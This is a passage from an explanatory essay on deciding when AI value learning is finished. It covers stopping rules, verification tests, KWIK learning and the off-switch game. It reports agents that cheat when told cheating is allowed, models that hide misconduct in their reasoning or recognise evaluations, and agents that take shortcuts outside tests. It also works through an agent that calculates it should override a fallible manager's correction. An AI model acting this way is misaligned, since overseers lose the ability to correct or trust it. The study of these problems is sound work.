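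Vaid trained a probe to detect when a small open model was reading that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (instructions permitted cheating), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to good conduct in general, not just in tests. Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to reveal misconduct in it.

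Testers can also limit their claims to the situations their results cover. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue it with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users bring different tasks.

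Even that claim depends on how realistic the simulation was. An AI judge was given pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated by Astra, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

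A firm can also restrict what the system may do. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable list includes every program it must allow and no forbidden one. The office could let its agent run only purchase scripts that follow a fixed template, with a price below the cap and an approved supplier. The gatekeeper would reject many harmless scripts, but it could check every script before it ran, and the office wouldn't need to find out which norm the agent had learned.

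## When may value learning be declared finished?

An office that checks every purchase script doesn't need to know which norm its agent has learned. But someone has to maintain the template and handle every script the gatekeeper rejects, and the manager will eventually want to stop answering questions and let the agent work. For many norm classes, no finite record can prove that the agent has converged, so the manager has to decide which risks to accept when stopping. The manager could use any of four rules to decide when to stop.

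| When to stop | What the rule guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| When every remaining norm permits what the agent will do | No forbidden acts | The intended norm is in the class, and the feedback is correct |
| After enough random tests without an error | A low error rate, with a stated confidence | Later requests resemble the tests, and testers recognize errors |
| When another question costs more than it is expected to save | The best expected result, given the agent's beliefs | The agent's beliefs and the estimated costs are sensible |
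| Never, but act alone only where the remaining norms agree | No forbidden acts | The intended norm is in the class, and someone can always answer |

### Stopping on a certificate

An agent with a certificate can stop learning immediately, because every norm that still fits the record permits everything the agent is prepared to do. Mansouri and colleagues compare this to developers watching a model's scores during training to decide when it is ready to use. But many classes of norms never yield a certificate. For example, if a general rule can have any finite list of exceptions, every new order might be one of them.

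The usual remedy is to narrow the class of candidate norms. For example, if only 20 known conditions can matter, 21 well-chosen verdicts are enough to identify the norm. The agent could assume that no other conditions matter, but then its certificate is only as reliable as that assumption.

Sometimes the firm can make the assumption true. The manager could announce that a new exception applies only after the agent has been told about it. Until then, any order that meets the known conditions is permitted by definition. This works for office supplies because the manager has the authority to decide what the agent may buy. It doesn't work for norms that nobody can set by announcement. If a cleaning product is dangerous, leaving it off the list of exceptions doesn't make it acceptable to buy.

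If a verdict ruled out every norm left in the version space, it would show that the hypothesis class is too narrow. But an agent that stopped asking for verdicts when it got its certificate will receive such a verdict only if somebody complains.

### Stopping after enough clean tests

The manager could instead accept a small error rate and check a random sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent is wrong about more than a fraction ε of requests. The chance that it gets n random requests all right is then less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This is no more than δ if

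n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For an error rate of 1% and a δ of 5%, the manager needs 300 tests without an error. For an error rate of one in a million, the number rises to about 3 million. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests. At the 1% error rate, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 691 tests instead of 300. If the manager wants to allow one error in the sample at that rate, 473 tests are enough for 95% confidence.

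The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above 1% would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The chance that an agent that passes is good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common good agents are.

Someone also has to judge every test. At one minute each, 3 million verdicts take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the manager overlooks half of the agent's errors at random, the required tests and hours both double. No number of tests will reveal a kind of error that the manager always overlooks.

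The calculation covers one fixed version of the agent. In practice an agent that fails will be corrected and tested again. If every version is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. Angluin deals with this by making the tests longer for each new hypothesis. One way to do it is to allow a false pass with probability δ/2 for the first version, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Version i then needs

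(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

tests, which comes to 369 for the first version and 993 for the tenth at the same 1% and 5%. A more economical split gives version i a share of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these shares also add up to 1. The tenth version then needs only 770 tests. Either way, each version needs fresh tests, because an agent that has just been corrected on the old ones may pass them without having improved elsewhere.

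A learner can stay within a tolerated error rate without finding out what the manager wanted to know. If exactly one of 2^n acts is forbidden, Angluin shows that exact learning can take up to 2^n − 1 equivalence queries, while approximate learning needs a number of random tests that grows only in proportion to n. But if the forbidden act never comes up in those tests, the learner may name the wrong act and still count as approximately right.

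The guarantee also applies only to requests like those in the tests. If some situations may become up to five times as common, the manager can allow for this by testing for an error rate of 0.2%, which takes 1,500 tests. If instead 2% of next year's requests are of a kind that did not come up in the tests, the agent might get all of them wrong. A bound of 1% then becomes about 3%, and further tests on this year's requests can't bring it below 2%. If the agent can recognize tests, all real use may be a new kind of situation.

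### Stopping when questions no longer pay

Under a fixed error rate, a wrong lamp counts as much as a ruinous contract. The manager could instead compare the cost of each question with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a permitted lamp is worth $10 to the firm, a forbidden one costs it $200, and a question takes $2 of the manager's time. If the agent thinks the lamp is forbidden with probability p, asking prevents an expected loss of $200 × p, so it is better to order without asking once p falls below 1%. If a forbidden order would cost $2 million, the agent should keep asking until p is below one in a million. If the loss is $200 per lamp but one answer settles 50 orders, asking is worthwhile until p falls below 0.02%.

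This is the most sensible rule if p is right. But an agent can be 99% confident that everything is permitted almost entirely because of its prior, and that confidence would also make it stop asking.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. The user chooses how much loss is acceptable, and the robot signals when it judges that it has seen enough demonstrations to stay within that limit. The rule doesn't assign a penalty to asking questions.

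The robot starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each demonstration, assuming that people choose better acts more often. It adopts the policy that is best for the most probable reward function. Then it draws many reward functions from its distribution and calculates how much the policy would lose under each one, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is acting at random. It stops asking if

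P(loss ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ 95%.

Because the robot has only a sample of reward functions, it adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, it checks roughly the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments: a grid, a road, a moon landing and a course with a lava pit. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches all of them. In the grid and road environments, the new rule almost always stopped at the right time, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that sets some aside. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same because the latest demonstrations all carried the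 same information.

In a study with 11 people, the acceptable loss was 0.3, and participants rated the final policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule had been used.

| | New rule | Policy stopped changing | Matched demonstrations set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
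| Road: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People also taught more efficiently than the simulated teachers, which demonstrated states at random. At the same acceptable loss, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people, even though 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% on the road were imperfect. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people chose more informative examples.

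Older methods that make weaker use of the data would need far more demonstrations. For an acceptable loss of 0.1 in comparable grids, one requires 1,624,056 and another 3,654,126. The new rule needs only a handful because it relies on the robot's own probabilities. It assumes that the robot and the person describe situations with the same features, that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that the model of human choice is right. If the manager cares about lawsuits and the agent has no feature for them, more demonstrations may make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. An average loss of 0.3 or even 0.1 can also include a rare disaster.

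Trinh and colleagues offer a variant that may suit a cautious firm better. The robot stops when it is confident that its policy beats an existing safe policy by a chosen margin. The manager then only has to decide whether the agent clearly improves on the current purchasing procedure.

### Examining a system that has finished learning

Checking a finished system can take fewer questions than teaching it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that any aligned robot passes and any misaligned one fails. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, or falls short of the optimal value by at most ε from any starting state.

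The test assumes that the robot acts optimally for its own reward function, which is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. Each case where one action is better than another under the human's values gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Most of these inequalities follow from others, so the test only needs the few that don't.

In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a green square. The reward is 50 for the green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the green square to crossing more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers crossing white squares to crossing water.

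Watching the robot act can't replace these questions. A robot that is indifferent between land and water might happen to stay on land during the test and walk into the water the next day. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which act the robot would take. They tried several ways of choosing states for such a test. Some were nearly always accurate, but none could rule out false passes.

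For a simulated car, researchers built tests from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories, without writing down the person's reward function. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions selected from 100 preferences. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can be enough for every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ. But each test is very demanding, because the tester must be able to build any test environment and see the robot's entire policy in it.

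The tests are short because they rest on the assumption that a robot always acts on one fixed reward function. If it does, a few answers determine its behavior everywhere. Santos-Grueiro's agents did not meet this assumption, and they avoided lava in tests but took shortcuts elsewhere. A six-question test is a reasonable check on a system whose structure the tester knows, such as a route planner with explicit weights. Nobody has established that a large language model has a fixed reward function of this kind.

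### Asking wherever the norms disagree

An agent can work while it is still learning if it acts alone where all the remaining norms give the same verdict and asks about everything else. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this standard in *Knows What It Knows*, usually abbreviated KWIK. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know," after which it sees the correct answer. Every answer it gives must be accurate, except for a small probability δ that the run fails, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

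One of their examples shows the danger of settling too soon. An agent has to find the lowest-cost route of three. It tries the middle one, which costs 13, and estimates that the other two cost 14. It then takes the middle route forever, and every trip confirms its estimates, but one of the other routes costs only 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data don't determine the cost of some stretches of that route, and would try it.

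If the class of norms is finite and the feedback is error-free, the learner can decide a case itself when all the remaining norms agree and ask when they don't. Each question eliminates at least one norm, so a class of N norms needs at most N − 1 questions. In another of their examples, a bar has ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to prevent it. There are 90 possible pairs, so the owner can learn to predict fights with at most 89 questions, although 1,024 groups of customers might turn up.

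The limit of N − 1 is sometimes unavoidable, for example when exactly one of a million acts is forbidden. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that a learner allowed one mistake doesn't need to ask at all in this case, because it can predict "permitted" until it is wrong.

For any finite class of norms, allowing the agent a few mistakes saves many questions. Suppose there are a million norms and the agent may make one mistake. It asks only if at least 1,000 of the remaining norms disagree with the majority, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each question then eliminates at least 1,000 norms, so the agent can ask at most 1,000 questions before its mistake. After the mistake, fewer than 1,000 norms remain, and telling them apart takes fewer than 1,000 further questions. A refined version of this strategy needs about 1,400 questions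 in total, and if two mistakes are allowed, 300 are enough.

That trade-off is good when a mistake means returning a lamp, but terrible when a single mistake could be the disaster the questions were meant to prevent.

The method also assumes that the intended norm is in the class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) calls this a major limitation of the standard model and studies a version without the assumption.

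### When mistakes are irreversible

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose mistakes can't be undone. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every act has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking. The goal is for the agent to become as safe as the mentor as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

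In general, value learning can never safely be declared finished. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and an answer about one gives no information about the others. The agent can't ask about most of them, so it has to guess. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent has asked about almost none of them. If it guesses wrong half the time and a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 4 in a million.

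The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension. The agent also needs *local generalization*, which means that following the mentor's advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as following the right advice. The agent mostly relies on a standard learning algorithm, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks the mentor whenever its situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the act it plans to take, which limits the harm from each mistake. Both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks then go to zero.

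The questions may become rare very slowly. If each situation is described by n numbers, the upper limit on the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million rounds if n is 1, and about 720,000 if n is 10. An agent may need fewer, but the limit doesn't guarantee that a manager will spend little time answering questions.

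Local generalization is also a strong assumption for norms. An order on December 31 is very similar to one on January 1, yet the end-of-year rule permits one and forbids the other. The agent will ask in January only if its measure of similarity separates the two dates. Some assumption of this kind seems necessary, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that must avoid every mistake can't generally succeed while asking less and less often.

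A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also be useful. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried acts leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. Some earlier definitions of success don't count the wrong choice as a failure, because they only require the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same place, so an agent that ruins its prospects fails. Under similar assumptions, an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often.

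An agent of this kind never declares its learning finished, but it has fewer reasons to ask as it learns. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor is a manager who misunderstands the firm's policy, the agent will come to follow that misunderstanding.

### Who declares the end?

An agent that decides when it has learned enough also decides when to stop taking feedback. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes whether an AI system has a reason to let a person stop it. The system's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the same model covers any choice about whether to leave a decision to a human.

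Let U be the value of the act to the person, with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the act only if U is positive. The system's gain from leaving the decision to that person is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the system's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the system thinks the act might be good and might be bad.

For example, suppose an order is worth either 10 or −10 to the firm. The table shows the expected value of each option for different levels of confidence that the order is good. In the last column, the manager makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

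| Agent's confidence | Order without asking | Leave it to a perfect manager | Leave it to a fallible manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With a perfect manager, the advantage of asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it disappears at 100%. With a fallible manager, an agent that is more than 95% confident calculates that it will do better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system that is certain of the person's preferences has reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't regard this as always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

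But the calculation is the same if the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose no norm in its class mentions lawsuits, and it has ruled out all but one. When the manager tries to stop an order from a supplier that is suing the firm, the agent assumes this is one of the 5% of cases in which the manager errs. With only one norm left, value learning looks finished to the agent, and it no longer has a reason of its own to accept correction.

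Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It can arise even if the agent is still uncertain. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that an order is good but can already predict that the manager will approve it. The manager's decision gives it no new information, so the agent gains nothing by asking first. Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them.

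### Keeping correction possible

One reply is to keep the agent uncertain by giving it a broad norm class and assigning no norm zero probability. This helps as long as people have something to teach it. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the agent's uncertainty must also be well calibrated, and that the agent must regard people's interventions as good evidence. Even then, if the agent has another source for the same information, it may prefer to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the agent can't learn from behavior alone how people's decisions reflect their values, so the designers have to build in an assumption about this.

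Another reply, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make themselves, is that people may know facts the agent doesn't. An agent that knows exactly what the manager values may not know that the warehouse flooded this morning, so it still has a reason to let the manager intervene. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this reason isn't dependable when each side has private information. In some cases, giving the human more information or the agent less makes the agent defer less. And an agent that knows everything the human knows again has no incentive to defer.

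The more robust approach is to make correction independent of what the agent believes about its values. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to train deference directly, by rewarding systems that accept correction and penalizing those that avoid shutdown. The hope is that such a system would remain *corrigible*, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down even when it is sure it is right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also drops the assumption that the AI is uncertain about preferences. It studies when to use limited human oversight, and the AI doesn't try to learn the human's reward function.

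Training the agent to defer would solve the problem in the table, because the agent would no longer compare the manager's error rate with its own. But "accept correction" is itself a norm that the agent has to learn from finitely many examples. It might learn "accept correction when the stakes are low" instead, and tests may not reveal the difference.

The firm can rely less on what the agent has learned if it controls the agent's access. If the bank releases payments only after the manager approves them, the manager can stop an order regardless of what the agent has learned. This works only if the agent can't get around the bank, which is a reasonable assumption for an ordering agent but a less reasonable one for a system that is very good at finding security flaws.

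None of the replies removes the need for someone other than the learner to declare value learning finished, and to be able to reverse that decision. The learner's confidence is useful evidence for the decision, but it shouldn't determine whether people can reverse it.

### Stopping for now

If learning stops too early, an error can repeat in every later order, and people have fewer chances to notice it because the agent no longer asks questions. The damage depends on how long the agent runs and whether its actions can be undone. If learning never stops, the manager has to keep answering questions, and one who faces 200 a day may start approving orders without reading them, so the answers carry little information. The agent can also pick up new errors, and each time its rule changes, earlier tests no longer cover it.

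The norms being learned may also change. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is best defined as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Values are abstract, so someone has to work out what they require in each new context. Different groups make conflicting demands, and the agents may influence the values they are supposed to follow. The review describes how researchers understand the term, so it can't show that alignment never ends, but its reasons apply to any norm that people are still working out. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant doubted that we would ever stop worrying that we had made a mistake by a standard we can't properly describe.

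For a norm like that, the manager can declare learning finished for particular kinds of act and for a limited time. Paper orders under $100 from the usual supplier might need no more questions until the end of the year. The agent might still ask about furniture whenever the remaining norms conflict, and long contracts might always need the manager's approval. Between reviews, the agent's rule stays fixed so that test results still apply to it. A new supplier or a new kind of request reopens learning for the orders it affects. So does any reliable refusal that the agent didn't expect, because it shows that the current norm is wrong.
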